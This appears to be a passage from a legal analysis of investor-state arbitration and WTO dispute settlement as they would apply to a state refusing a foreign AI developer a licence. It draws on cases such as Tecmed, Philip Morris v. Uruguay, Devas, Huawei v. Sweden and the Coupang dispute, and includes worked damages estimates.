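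N's case falls between refusal and revocation, because N never held a licence but was already doing business lawfully when A began to require one. The refusal closes a working business, as a revocation would. A would stress that it had never found N safe or promised N anything.

### A landfill permit and cigarette packs

Two awards show how differently tribunals can treat a state that regulates for health or safety.

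In *Tecmed v. Mexico*, a Spanish company bought a hazardous-waste landfill near Hermosillo in 1996. Residents protested, and the company agreed to relocate if it could keep the landfill open in the meantime. In November 1998, Mexico's environmental agency refused to renew the annual operating permit and ordered the landfill to close. The agency cited breaches of the permit, such as exceeding limits on waste. But the authority responsible for inspections had punished these only with fines and had found no significant danger to health or the environment. In 2003, the tribunal concluded that the agency had mainly responded to political pressure. It found the burden on the investor disproportionate to the public aim, and held that Mexico had indirectly expropriated the investment and breached its duty of fair and equitable treatment.

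*Philip Morris v. Uruguay* concerned two tobacco rules from 2008 and 2009. One allowed only a single version of each cigarette brand, and the other required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of the pack. The company stopped selling seven of its thirteen products and sued under Switzerland's treaty with Uruguay. In 2016, the tribunal rejected all its claims. It found that the rules had not destroyed the value of the business and were a valid use of the state's police powers, meaning its ordinary authority to protect the public. Uruguay had not carried out its own studies of every measure, but the tribunal accepted that a country with limited resources could rely on the evidence behind the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. One arbitrator dissented because he thought the single-version rule was arbitrary.

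Refusing N a licence resembles *Tecmed* in its effect, since one administrative decision ends a business. A's licensing law looks more like Uruguay's rules if it applies to every developer and rests on international evidence of danger. If A had no AI laboratory of its own, it could probably rely on an AI agreement's scientific findings in the same way. As at the WTO, though, those findings would contain little about N in particular.

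### Fair and equitable treatment

Almost 95% of investment treaties promise fair and equitable treatment, according to Kryvoi. N could try to prove that A broke an assurance, decided arbitrarily or followed an unfair procedure.

An assurance is strong evidence if it is specific. Suppose A's technology minister had written to N that building a $400 million data centre would secure N's right to operate. N could say that it invested because of that promise. A brochure inviting AI companies to A would be much weaker evidence. Eftekhar argues that a company which invested before any AI law existed might claim that strict new rules frustrated its expectations. But the tribunal in *Philip Morris* held that general legislation does not amount to a promise that the law will stay the same. The argument will also be weaker for later investments, because a developer that invests in 2026, while governments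 are openly debating AI licences, can hardly claim that it expected to remain unregulated.

*Tecmed* set a much higher standard, requiring governments to act consistently, unambiguously and with total transparency, so that investors could know all the rules in advance. Many later tribunals have considered this unrealistic. An AI regulator would find it particularly hard to meet, because its tests have to change as models acquire new abilities.

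N may have more success challenging the procedure. It could show, for example, that A changed the test after N applied, ignored the results N submitted, or gave no reasons. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* considers this protection especially relevant when a state restricts AI without public justification. In 2016, Turkey refused a payments licence to an online company that had not moved its computer systems into the country, and the company left. Kryvoi thinks the company might have based a claim on a sudden change in the regulatory environment. The facts are close to N's, but nobody brought the claim, so the example is weak evidence of how a tribunal would rule.

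A would answer that it applied published criteria in good faith and gave N a chance to respond. Its position would be stronger if the BIT tied fair and equitable treatment to the minimum standard in customary international law, because breaching that standard generally requires more serious misconduct.

### National treatment and Coupang

For national treatment, N must show that A treated it less favourably than a domestic developer in "like circumstances". A could reply that the two firms' safety records put them in different circumstances. In a WTO dispute, A would normally have to raise that argument under the exceptions. Investment tribunals are more willing to consider a genuine regulatory reason when they compare the firms. They are less sympathetic to protectionism, and in *S.D. Myers v. Canada* a tribunal found a breach because Canada had adopted a policy to favour a local investor.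 If the BIT also promises MFN treatment, N could compare itself with P in the same way.

A current dispute in South Korea shows how investors build such a claim. Coupang, an American-listed company that runs South Korea's largest online shop, discovered in November 2025 that a former employee had gained access to about 33 million customer accounts. In their *Notice of Intent to Bring Arbitration Claims Against the Republic of Korea* (2026), the American investment firms Greenoaks and Altimeter accuse the government of using the breach as a pretext to help Coupang's Korean and Chinese competitors. They say the former employee kept data from only about 3,000 accounts. They invoke the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, including its clauses on discrimination, expropriation, and fair and equitable treatment.

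Much of their evidence consists of comparisons:

- SK Telecom, a Korean phone company, received a fine of $91 million after a cyberattack involving the SIM card data of at least 23 million customers.
- Kakao Pay, a Korean payments company, was fined $15 million after sending 40 million customers' records to a Singapore affiliate of the Chinese company Alipay.
- Coupang had to pay more than $100 million for allegedly favouring its own products in search results, while its Korean competitor Naver paid $23 million in a similar case.

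The investors also quote President Lee Jae Myung's call for fines "so severe that they go out of business" and a threat by the head of the competition authority to suspend Coupang's operations.

These comparisons prove less than the investors suggest. Korean law allows data protection fines of up to 3% of annual sales, so a larger company can face a larger fine for the same conduct. In June 2026, the data protection regulator fined Coupang 624.7 billion won (Lee 2026, *Coupang's Korean dominance*), or about 1.7% of its annual sales, which have averaged about 36 trillion won. A tribunal would need to know what percentage of sales each of the other companies was fined, and would need evidence of how careless each had been. The official statements are more damaging to the government because they suggest that it wanted a severe penalty before its regulators had finished investigating.

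South Korea denies discriminating against Coupang, and its foreign ministry said that the authorities had acted under domestic law (Kim, 2026, *South Korea disputes US congressional report claiming discrimination against Seattle-based Coupang*). That is only a partial answer, since officials can apply a valid law unequally. A Korean lawmaker interviewed in *Coupang uses US lobbying to frame Korean sanctions as discrimination* (Lee, 2026) makes the better argument that the sanctions concern what Coupang did and that regulators have also acted against Korean companies.

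The treaty claim has made little visible progress. Three more groups of investors gave notice in February, and South Korea had hired lawyers by early March, according to Financial News (2026). Lee (2026) reported in March that Greenoaks and Altimeter had withdrawn a separate request for an American trade investigation but said they would continue with arbitration. Asia Business Daily explains that investors may file a formal claim 90 days after giving notice. That period ended in the spring, but no formal claim appears to be public.

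Coupang, meanwhile, filed two lawsuits in the Korean courts in October against fines of about 620 billion won, according to The News International's *Coupang files lawsuits to contest record $462 million South Korean data breach* (2026). On 5 November, a Seoul court rejected what The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026) calls an "injunction lawsuit" over a fine of about 423 billion won. The court ruled so quickly that it may only have refused interim relief, although the newspaper also reports that the court saw no need to nullify the fine.

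The Coupang dispute is an imperfect comparison for N's case because Coupang has faced fines and threats but has not lost a licence. The dispute does show that a company's shareholders can bring their own claims. If N has large shareholders from a third country, A may also face claims under its treaty with that country. A's ministers would be wise to say nothing about N while the regulator is considering N's application.

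### Indirect expropriation

To prove indirect expropriation, a developer must show that the host state substantially deprived it of its investment and that the effect was lasting. A six-month suspension would probably not qualify, though an AI company could miss a whole generation of models in that time. Lower profits would not be enough either, as the tribunal held in Philip Morris v. Uruguay.

N's subsidiary might lose its entire business, but the data centre would still have some value because N could perhaps sell its chips or rent the building to a licensed developer. A would argue that N had lost only a use of its property. In *Tecmed*, the land had little other use because it contained hazardous waste. A data centre is more adaptable, so N's expropriation claim is weaker unless A also stops N from selling or leasing the equipment, or the tribunal treats the AI business as separate from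 the building.

A may not have to pay compensation even for a complete loss. Under the police powers doctrine, a state need not compensate investors for a measure adopted in good faith, without discrimination and with due process, to protect the public. Many newer treaties say that such measures amount to indirect expropriation only in rare circumstances. If A tested every developer and found that N's model helped users make biological weapons, it could rely on this doctrine with some confidence. If A refused N because it had already issued all five licences, the tribunal would probably ask why A needed to close an existing business to keep to its limit. N could suggest a transition period or a sixth licence as more proportionate.

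### Forced transfer of technology

State A might agree to license developer N only if N discloses its model. Kryvoi suggests that a treaty could prohibit a state from requiring access to an AI company's algorithms or models as a condition of approval, even if the state called this a transparency rule. Most BITs contain no such prohibition, so N would first need to find one in its treaty or in a newer trade agreement.

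Treaty bans on forced technology transfer may not cover an ordinary inspection. The draft investment agreement between the European Union and China, for example, prohibits requirements to transfer technology to "a natural person or an enterprise". A regulator is neither, and it takes nothing away if it examines N's weights on N's premises. N's claim would be much stronger if A required it to give a copy of the weights to a state-owned AI company, or if the regulator shared what it learned with N's competitors. Under a treaty without such a ban, N could still argue that a leak had destroyed the value of its trade secrets.

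Requiring licensees to spend money in a particular way can also breach a treaty. In *Mobil and Murphy v. Canada*, a tribunal found that Canada had breached a clause of the North American Free Trade Agreement by making offshore oil companies spend part of their revenue on local research. If A required every licensed developer to fund safety research at A's universities, it could breach a treaty with a similar clause, even if the research was useful.

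### Borrowing arbitration rights from another treaty

A developer may have a good claim but no suitable tribunal to hear it. Tribunals disagree about whether a most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause can also give investors the better arbitration rights in the host state's other treaties. On 26 June 2026, the Swedish Supreme Court held that it can.

Zaza Okuashvili, a citizen of both the United Kingdom and Georgia, had a tax dispute with Georgia. The treaty between the two countries provided for arbitration at ICSID, the World Bank's centre, which does not hear claims by nationals against their own state. Okuashvili relied on the treaty's most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause to use the arbitration terms in Georgia's treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg, which offers a choice of forums that includes the Arbitration Institute in Stockholm (the SCC). The tribunal accepted jurisdiction by a majority, but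 a Swedish appeal court reversed its decision.

Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different* sets out the Supreme Court's reasoning. A state must consent unequivocally to arbitration, but it can do so through an MFN clause, depending on the clause's wording. The British treaty's clause applied to Articles 1 to 11, including Article 8 on disputes. The court then compared the two treaties' arbitration provisions as a whole. The British treaty had a shorter waiting period and allowed mediation, but the court gave more weight to the choice of forums in the other treaty. An investor who borrows such provisions must accept all of them, even the inconvenient ones. The court sent the case back to the appeal court to decide whether Okuashvili met the borrowed treaty's conditions.

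N could use this reasoning if its BIT offered only one forum, that forum was closed to it, and another of A's treaties offered more. The BIT would also need an MFN clause that clearly extends to disputes. The ruling would help less if N's treaty had no investor arbitration, because both of Georgia's treaties provided for it. The decision does not bind courts outside Sweden, but it could have wide effects because 121 bilateral treaties give Sweden or the SCC some role in investor disputes.

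### Valuing N's loss

If N wins, the tribunal could base damages on what N spent or on what it would have earned. N bought assets with its $400 million. If it can sell them for $150 million after the refusal, its sunk cost, the money it cannot recover, is $250 million.

To calculate lost profit, suppose the business would have produced $120 million in cash at the end of each year for eight years, after which the assets would have been worthless. A dollar due later is worth less than a dollar today, partly because the business might fail, so the tribunal discounts each payment. At 12% a year, the present value in millions of dollars is 120 × (1 − 1.12⁻⁸) ÷ 0.12, or about 596. N still has the $150 million from selling its assets, so its loss is about $446 million. The result changes considerably with the assumptions, as the table shows. The last row assumes the licence would have lasted only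 three years and that N could then have sold the assets for $60 million, worth about $43 million today.

| Method | Calculation ($ million) | Damages before interest |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 400 − 150 | $250 million |
| Lost profit, eight years, 12% discount | 596 − 150 | $446 million |
| Lost profit, eight years, 20% discount | 460 − 150 | $310 million |
| Lost profit, three years, 12% discount | 288 + 43 − 150 | $181 million |

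A would ask for the higher discount rate, because a competitor could make N's model obsolete within months. A would also argue for the shorter licence, under which the business would never have earned back its $400 million. N would cite any assurance that it could renew the licence.

All the profit figures assume that N would have got a licence. If A's only mistake was an unfair procedure, N might have failed a fair test as well. A tribunal that put N's chance of passing at 50% might award about $223 million instead of $446 million, or might reject the claim for lost profits as too speculative.

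*Tecmed* suggests that N should not count on the larger sums. The company valued its landfill at about $52 million, based on future earnings. The tribunal thought the landfill's operating history was too short for reliable forecasts, and awarded about $5.5 million. It started with the roughly $4 million the company had paid for the landfill, then added later investments and two years of profit. N would face the same objection if it had been selling in A for only a year or two.

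N would also have to separate the losses A caused from losses with other causes. Coupang's shares have fallen by more than half since it disclosed the data breach, but investors may have sold because of the breach as well as the government's response. If a serious safety failure had driven away N's customers before A refused the licence, A would not have to pay for those losses.

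## Security defences against investors

Even if N proves that A breached the BIT, A may argue that it refused the licence to protect its security. At the WTO, that defence depends on one clause that applies to every member, but investment treaties differ. Some have no security clause, others have one but let a tribunal review the state's invocation of it, and a few require the tribunal to accept the invocation. A could therefore owe hundreds of millions of dollars for the same refusal under one treaty and nothing under another.

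### How the clauses differ

Many older BITs, including China's treaties with Sweden and the Netherlands, have no security clause. Under such a treaty, the tribunal would consider A's security concerns when deciding whether the refusal was arbitrary, discriminatory or expropriatory. If it found a breach, A could still plead necessity, a defence that customary international law gives every state. A would have to show that refusing N was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that A had not contributed to the situation. These conditions are so strict that tribunals disagreed about whether Argentina met them even during its financial collapse of 2001.

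A reviewable clause protects measures that are, for example, "directed to" or "necessary for" the protection of essential security interests. Many such clauses do not require a war or an international emergency, a requirement that would be A's main difficulty under the GATS. Some clauses add the words "it considers", which leave more of the judgment to the state. A tribunal could probably still ask whether the state had acted in good faith, as WTO panels have done when interpreting the same words.

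Some trade agreements prevent investment tribunals from reviewing a state's security defence. The agreement between the United States and Colombia has an exception for measures that a party considers necessary for its essential security. Under a footnote to this exception, a tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" if a party invokes it in an investment arbitration. The agreement between the United States and South Korea has a similar footnote.

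Suppose A refuses N a licence because A's security service believes that N's home state could order N to spy on its customers.

| Clause in the BIT | What the tribunal decides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whether A breached the treaty and, if so, whether it can prove necessity | N can win if A had little evidence or treated it unfairly |
| Reviewable | Whether the refusal protected essential security and, under some wordings, whether A needed to go so far | A can win, but may lose wholly or partly if it had other motives |
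| Binding | Whether A has invoked the clause | N loses |

A security clause also works differently from the defence of necessity. In 2007, a committee reviewing an award against Argentina explained that if such a clause applies, the treaty's main duties do not, so there is no breach to excuse. Necessity only excuses a breach that has already occurred, and the state may still have to pay compensation. A state would therefore much prefer to have a security clause.

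### One satellite contract, two awards

In 2005, the Indian company Devas agreed to lease satellite capacity from Antrix, the state-owned commercial arm of India's space agency. Devas planned to use the satellites' radio spectrum for broadband and multimedia services. In February 2011, the Indian cabinet's security committee decided to annul the contract. It said the country needed the spectrum for defence and paramilitary forces, but also for railways, other public services and "societal needs".

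Devas's Mauritian shareholders sued India under its treaty with Mauritius (*CC/Devas v. India*), and Deutsche Telekom, which also held a stake in Devas, sued under India's treaty with Germany. White & Case reports that the *CC/Devas* tribunal accepted India's security defence for 60% of the contract termination and reduced the damages, while the Deutsche Telekom tribunal rejected the defence entirely.

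India's investment treaty with Mauritius protects action "directed to" essential security. In 2016, a tribunal applied that clause to India's decision to take back spectrum allocated to Devas. The majority held that India did not have to prove it had no other option, and gave it wide latitude to assess its military needs. But it did not accept that running railways was an essential security interest. It roughly estimated that the military could reasonably claim up to 60% of the spectrum, and held that India had expropriated the rest. India therefore did not have to pay compensation for the part of its decision that protected security.

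India's treaty with Germany allows restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for essential security. The *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal asked whether India had annulled the contract mainly to protect its security, and whether the annulment was objectively necessary for that purpose, given any reasonable alternatives. In 2017, it found that India had acted from several motives and had not shown that its military needs required it to annul the whole contract. The tribunal therefore rejected the defence and held that India had breached its duty of fair and equitable treatment.

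The stricter wording explains much of the difference, but probably not all of it. The phrase "to the extent necessary" could also support dividing a measure into necessary and unnecessary parts. The two tribunals also differed in how they treated a government that had both good and bad reasons for the same decision.

A developer licence is harder to divide than spectrum, but A could still treat N's customers differently. Suppose that A's security concerns relate only to government departments and power companies, which provide 60% of N's business. Suppose also that N's whole loss is $446 million, the higher of the earlier estimates for an eight-year licence. A tribunal following *Devas* might award only 40% of that loss, or about $178 million. A tribunal following *Deutsche Telekom* would ask why A had not just barred N from serving those customers. If A had no good answer, it could be liable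 for the full amount.

### Canada's review of a phone company

The claimant in *Global Telecom v. Canada* was an Egyptian company that invested in a new Canadian mobile operator with a local partner in 2008. Canadian law at the time restricted foreign control of phone companies, so Global Telecom held much of its stake in non-voting shares. When Canada relaxed the restriction in 2012, the company tried to convert these into voting shares. Canada reviewed the plan on national security grounds under the Investment Canada Act, and the conversion did not go ahead.

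The tribunal dismissed the company's claims in 2020, though one arbitrator partly dissented. White & Case notes that the tribunal deferred significantly to Canada's security decision. The case also helps A because Canada added the national security review to its law in 2009, after the company first invested. A state can therefore introduce a review after an investor arrives without necessarily breaching its treaty.

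But Global Telecom lost only the chance to take control of a business in which it already owned shares. It kept those shares and could sell them. A refusal that closes N's entire AI business does much more damage, so a tribunal might want a fuller explanation before deferring to A.

### When the tribunal must accept the defence

The American developer Angel Seda and other investors were building a luxury property project near Medellín when Colombian prosecutors seized the land, suspecting that it had earlier links to organised crime. The investors sued under the agreement between the United States and Colombia, and Colombia invoked the security exception with the binding footnote. In June 2024, the tribunal in *Seda v. Colombia* accepted the defence and dismissed the claims.

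Although a seized building project has little in common with an AI company, the reasoning would apply to N in much the same way. If N's BIT contained such a footnote, A would not have to show that N was dangerous, that its own developers were safer, or that it had considered a milder measure. The tribunal also could not divide the decision as in *Devas*. N might argue that its dispute had nothing to do with security, but the footnote would leave the tribunal little power to act on that argument.

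South Korea might invoke its similar footnote against Coupang's American investors. So far, it has defended its treatment of Coupang as ordinary enforcement of domestic law. If it later claimed that fines for a data breach protected its essential security, the claim would look opportunistic and could damage relations with Washington. Other governments also have reason to avoid invoking these clauses routinely, since their own companies abroad could lose protection if treaty partners began to do the same.

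### Huawei v. Sweden

*Huawei v. Sweden* is probably the pending investment case closest to a dispute over an AI developer licence. Sweden's regulator used licence conditions to keep a named foreign technology company out of a market on security grounds. The analogy is imperfect because Sweden licensed Huawei's customers, the mobile operators, and restricted what they could buy.

In April 2020, the Swedish telecoms regulator, PTS, invited operators to an auction of 5G frequencies. On 20 October, it admitted four of them on the condition that they install no new products from the Chinese suppliers Huawei or ZTE in the central functions of their networks. They also had to remove existing Huawei and ZTE products from those functions by 1 January 2025. The licences run until the end of 2045.

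Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) makes three claims under the treaty between China and Sweden: that Sweden denied it fair and equitable treatment, that Sweden discriminated in favour of Swedish companies, and that Sweden expropriated its investments without compensation. The treaty contains no express duty of national treatment, so Huawei relies on the treaty's most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause to borrow that duty from Sweden's treaty with Hong Kong. Huawei estimates lost revenue of 5.2 billion kronor, about €520 million, for 2021 to 2025 alone. Any award for that period would probably be lower, because earning the revenue would also have cost Huawei money.

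Huawei's strongest points concern how Sweden reached its decision to exclude the company. In May 2020, the regulator, PTS, said publicly that the security police and armed forces had not excluded any supplier. According to one operator's letter, these agencies confirmed on 3 September that their assessment was unchanged, and on 30 September they recommended excluding Huawei. The operators had four days to comment on the agencies' reports, but Huawei had no opportunity to comment. PTS's stated reason for the exclusion was that using the products "may harm Sweden's security". In 2019, PTS had also advised the government to adopt general security rules instead of setting different conditions for each group of licences.

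Other arguments from Huawei are weaker. It says the decision in effect gave its Swedish rival Ericsson a monopoly, but one of its own exhibits is an announcement that two of the operators had chosen both Ericsson and the Finnish company Nokia. Huawei also says it has never had a security incident in Sweden, which does not address the fear about what the Chinese government might order it to do in the future.

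Sweden can point out that its courts reviewed the ban. According to NDTV, a Stockholm court upheld it in June 2021, reasoning that only the security police and the armed forces had an overall picture of the threat. TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network* reports that an appeal court later agreed. These rulings help to show that Huawei's subsidiary had a legal remedy, but a court that relied so heavily on the security agencies may not have tested their evidence thoroughly. The rulings also do not decide whether Sweden breached the treaty.

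#### Sweden's request to split the case

In February 2023, Sweden asked the tribunal to split the proceedings and decide two objections first. The first was that the treaty did not protect investments that a Chinese company held through another country. Huawei owned its Swedish subsidiary through a Dutch one. The second was that Huawei had never had a right to supply Sweden's 5G networks. Sweden said that success on either objection would end the case.

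The tribunal refused in March and gave its reasons in ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023). It saw nothing in the treaty's plain text that limited protection to a particular ownership structure. Huawei was also claiming losses in 4G, fixed-line and future networks, so a ruling on the 5G objection might not end the case. The tribunal would also need to study Huawei's contracts, Swedish telecoms law and the ban itself, and much of that evidence would come up again when it considered whether Sweden had breached the treaty.

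The tribunal stressed that it was deciding only how to manage the case, so Sweden may still win on either objection. But the order suggests that A may not be able to end N's claim quickly by arguing that N never had a right to a licence. N could reply that the refusal also damaged its subsidiary and its existing contracts, and the tribunal might want to hear all the issues together.

#### The European Commission's intervention

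In April 2024, the European Commission asked to take part in the case to explain the EU's rules on 5G security and the freedom EU law gives member states to protect their essential security. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024), the tribunal allowed 20 pages on the 5G rules but refused the second subject. It said that how much deference it owed Sweden was a question of international law, including the treaty, not EU law.

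A might have joined an AI agreement that lets each state judge for itself which developers threaten its security. N's home state never joined, so a tribunal hearing a claim under the BIT would probably not treat that rule as settling how much to defer to A.

The tribunal also noted that the Commission was "not a neutral party", because it had said publicly that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers. The Commission could still make a submission, but the tribunal would not accept it as an independent expert. An international AI body that had already endorsed N's exclusion could face the same objection.

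#### No award after almost five years

The hearing took place in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) then allowed each side up to 135,000 words of further argument over two rounds and set the last deadline for submissions on costs in June 2025. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, listed the case as pending in mid-2026, and no award appears to be public as of December 2026. Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, who presides over the tribunal, also presided in *Deutsche Telekom*, but that tribunal applied a security clause, which the Swedish treaty lacks.

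Huawei filed its request for arbitration against Sweden in January 2022. After a wait that long, an award might compensate N for losing the market but would do little to help it get back in. White & Case reports that Huawei has also threatened arbitration against most of the other European states in the law firm's survey of 5G restrictions, but describes only the Swedish case as under way.

### Wingtech, Nexperia and the Netherlands

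Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes basic chips for cars and other products, has belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech since 2019. On 30 September 2025, after reports that Nexperia would move part of its business to China, the Dutch economy minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law. The order let the minister block or reverse the company's decisions.

In October, Nexperia's non-Chinese executives separately persuaded an Amsterdam court to impose emergency measures on the company. As a result, an interim chief executive took over and most of the shares went into a trust. China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips, and the minister suspended the order on 19 November after assurances that the restrictions would end.

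Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* examines the order under the Dutch treaty with China. It questions whether the order was an expropriation, because the minister had not yet used it to block any company decision. It describes a breach of fair and equitable treatment as more plausible, but argues that even misusing an emergency law would not be enough without something like bad faith or a blatant disregard of the law. Wingtech might have a stronger claim against the court's measures, which affected its control of the company more directly. A state is responsible for its courts' actions under international law, but an investor challenging them usually has to prove a serious failure of justice.

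The treaty has no security clause, so the Netherlands would have to rely on necessity. The economy ministry said it wanted to prevent Nexperia's products from becoming unavailable "in an emergency", which suggests that no emergency had begun. The Netherlands would therefore have difficulty showing an imminent peril. A would have the same problem if it refused N because of something N's home state might do in a future crisis.

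Wolters Kluwer also considers a possible claim under the treaty's promise that investors may freely transfer their capital abroad. In an earlier case against Pakistan, a tribunal applied such a promise to ships the state had detained. If A refused N a licence and then stopped N from taking its data centre's chips home, N could make a similar argument.

Wingtech has threatened a treaty claim, but no filed claim against the Netherlands appears to be public as of December 2026. *Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure* (Sterling, 2026) reported that the company gave formal notice on 15 October 2025 and was seeking up to $8 billion. The notice only opened a six-month period for settlement talks, which ended in April 2026, although some accounts call it a notice of arbitration. On 11 May, IO+ (2026) reported that Wingtech still intended to begin arbitration.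 Legal experts cited by Techzine think full compensation is unlikely.

Wingtech's lawsuit in China is against three Nexperia companies and three of their Dutch executives, not the Dutch state, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026). Wingtech disclosed the case on 23 May, after a court in Guangdong had agreed to hear it. The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government’s semiconductor seizure* notes that the court has no jurisdiction over the Dutch government but could order remedies against Nexperia's operations in China. If N's home state had a law like China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, N might use it against companies from A that helped carry out A's decision.

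### Hikvision and Canada

In June 2025, Canada ordered Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, to end all operations in the country. Canada acted under the Investment Canada Act, the same law it had used to review Global Telecom's plan. White & Case reports that Canada cited Hikvision's duty under Chinese law to assist state security bodies and the resulting risk of espionage. Hikvision challenged the order in Canada's Federal Court. By late September, it had also notified Canada of a dispute under the Canada-China investment treaty, but no filed treaty claim appears to be public.

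This order resembles what A did to N more closely than the Swedish ban does, because it closed an existing foreign business. Hikvision would face obstacles that N might not. The security exception in the treaty between Canada and China allows a state to take measures "it considers necessary", but only in listed situations such as war, an international emergency or trade in arms. The treaty also bars arbitration over Canada's decisions on whether to permit an investment that is subject to a national security review. A tribunal would first have to decide whether an order to close an established company counts as such a decision. If it does, Hikvision's main remedy is in the Canadian courts.

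### Danish compensation for removing Huawei equipment

On 24 June 2026, a Danish court ordered the state to compensate TDC NET, Denmark's largest operator of digital infrastructure, for a measure taken for security reasons. The company had used Huawei equipment in part of its fibre network since 2011 and signed a new agreement with Huawei in 2020. A law that took effect in 2021 allowed the authorities to prohibit equipment they considered a security risk, and in 2023 the Centre for Cybersecurity ordered TDC NET to remove the Huawei equipment.

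*Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m* (Xu, 2026) reports that the Eastern High Court awarded TDC NET 80 million kroner, about $12 million, of the 195 million it had sought. The court treated the state's order to TDC NET as an expropriation under the Danish constitution. It gave weight to the fact that TDC NET had built its network in good faith and in practice had to replace all of it. The order also targeted TDC NET specifically and went "beyond ordinary regulation".

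The judgment separates whether a state may act to protect its security from who should pay when it does. The court left the order in place but required Denmark to pay compensation. The judgment is not a precedent for an investment tribunal, because the court applied domestic law and the claimant was a Danish customer of Huawei rather than Huawei itself.

A's refusal could lead to similar claims under domestic law. Suppose a hospital group in A had spent three years building its record system around N's models and now had to replace it. The group could not use the BIT, because it is a domestic company, but it might have a claim under A's constitution, and a security clause in the BIT would not protect A from that claim. The group would probably need to show that the refusal had imposed an unusual burden on it in particular, since the Danish court relied partly on how specifically the order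 had targeted TDC NET.

### Preparing a security defence

States have generally been better placed when they could connect the measure to a specific security risk. Canada, in explaining why it closed Hikvision, identified the source of the danger and how it might arise, whereas the Swedish regulator said little more than that a danger existed. Before refusing N, A could send it a summary of the concern, without any secret intelligence, and let it reply.

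A should also make sure that its internal documents support this explanation. India's decision mentioned railways and societal needs alongside defence, and as a result India lost part of its case before one tribunal and had a weaker argument before the other. As at the WTO, N's lawyers would look for signs of protectionism in A's records, and the tribunal would give little weight to a reason first written down for the arbitration.

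Reasons based on a developer's home law are hard to apply consistently. White & Case points out that American law can require companies to disclose data they control wherever they operate, while Chinese law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. If P's home state had such a law too, A would need to explain why it trusted P. A might have a good reason, such as a military alliance with P's home state or past cyberattacks by N's home state, but it should record that reason when it grants P's licence.

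A should also consider whether a narrower measure would work. Sweden gave operators more than four years to remove existing equipment from central functions, which makes its ban easier to defend than an immediate one. A could, for example, license N on condition that N process sensitive data on servers that A's inspectors can examine. If A believed that only a complete refusal would work, it could still give N a year to wind down and let N sell its chips abroad. N could still bring a claim, but its losses would be smaller and the refusal would look less like a punishment.

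## What losing a case costs a state

A WTO ruling would require A to change its licensing decision, while an investment award would require it to pay N but would usually leave the refusal in place. In practice, A may find it much easier to avoid complying with the ruling than to avoid paying the award.

### From a panel report to retaliation

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* aims first to have the unlawful measure withdrawn. Members adopt a panel report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party appeals or all the members present, including the winner, reject it. The losing state then has a reasonable period to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If the two sides disagree about whether it has complied, they go back to a panel.

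A state that still hasn't complied must negotiate compensation if the complainant asks. Compensation is voluntary and usually consists of better market access rather than cash. If the two sides cannot agree within 20 days, the complainant can ask for permission to retaliate by suspending obligations it owes to the losing state. Members can refuse the request only by consensus. The losing state can ask arbitrators to check the amount of retaliation, which must match the harm to the complainant's trade.

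The complainant should retaliate in the same sector if that is practicable and effective. Otherwise, it should turn to other sectors under the same agreement, and to a different agreement only in serious circumstances. N's home state would therefore start with services, perhaps by restricting A's software firms and consultants.

Under the official timetable, consultations, a panel case without an appeal, and the compliance period together take more than two years, and real cases often take much longer. The European Union complained about American duties on Spanish olives in January 2019. In December 2025, WTO members let it retaliate by up to $13.64 million a year, according to the WTO (2025). Even authorized retaliation would not reopen A's market to N.

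### An appeal that nobody can hear

When a state appeals, WTO members cannot consider the panel report until the appeal is over. Three members of the Appellate Body must hear each appeal, but all its seats are vacant. WTO members fill the seats by consensus, so the United States can block every appointment by itself. It did so for the hundredth time in September 2026, as Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports, and for the 102nd time on 24 November, when 132 WTO members supported the proposal to fill the seats. The US government argues that the Appellate Body created obligations that WTO members had never accepted, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

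The Inflation Reduction Act case shows how an appeal stops the process. Members were due to consider the panel report on 24 February 2026, but the United States appealed and the chair removed the report from the agenda, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). No period for compliance has begun, and China cannot get permission to retaliate. Congress abolished the clean vehicle tax credit, one of the credits China had challenged, but through a domestic budget law passed before the panel ruled.

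Other governments also avoid rulings this way. The European Union and Indonesia both appealed a report on EU steel duties in November 2025, although the EU regularly calls for a working appeals system.

Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) found no reported movement on dispute settlement reform between December 2024 and early September 2026. In October, members held an information session that covered making panel reports final. That change would stop a losing state from avoiding a ruling by appealing it, but it would also leave states with no way to correct a panel's legal mistakes.

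### The interim appeal arrangement

Some members have instead agreed to send appeals to arbitrators under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), created in 2020. The arbitrators are drawn at random from a pool of ten. The parties accept the award as final, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation then apply.

Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the arrangement to 62 members that account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The 62 include the European Union and each of its 27 member states. China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil, Australia and Singapore also participate. The March list of participants in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) does not include the United States, India or South Korea.

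The arrangement applies only if both sides of a dispute belong to it. If A were a member and N came from China, A could not escape a ruling by appealing to the empty Appellate Body. A could do so if N came from the United States, unless the two governments agreed otherwise for that case.

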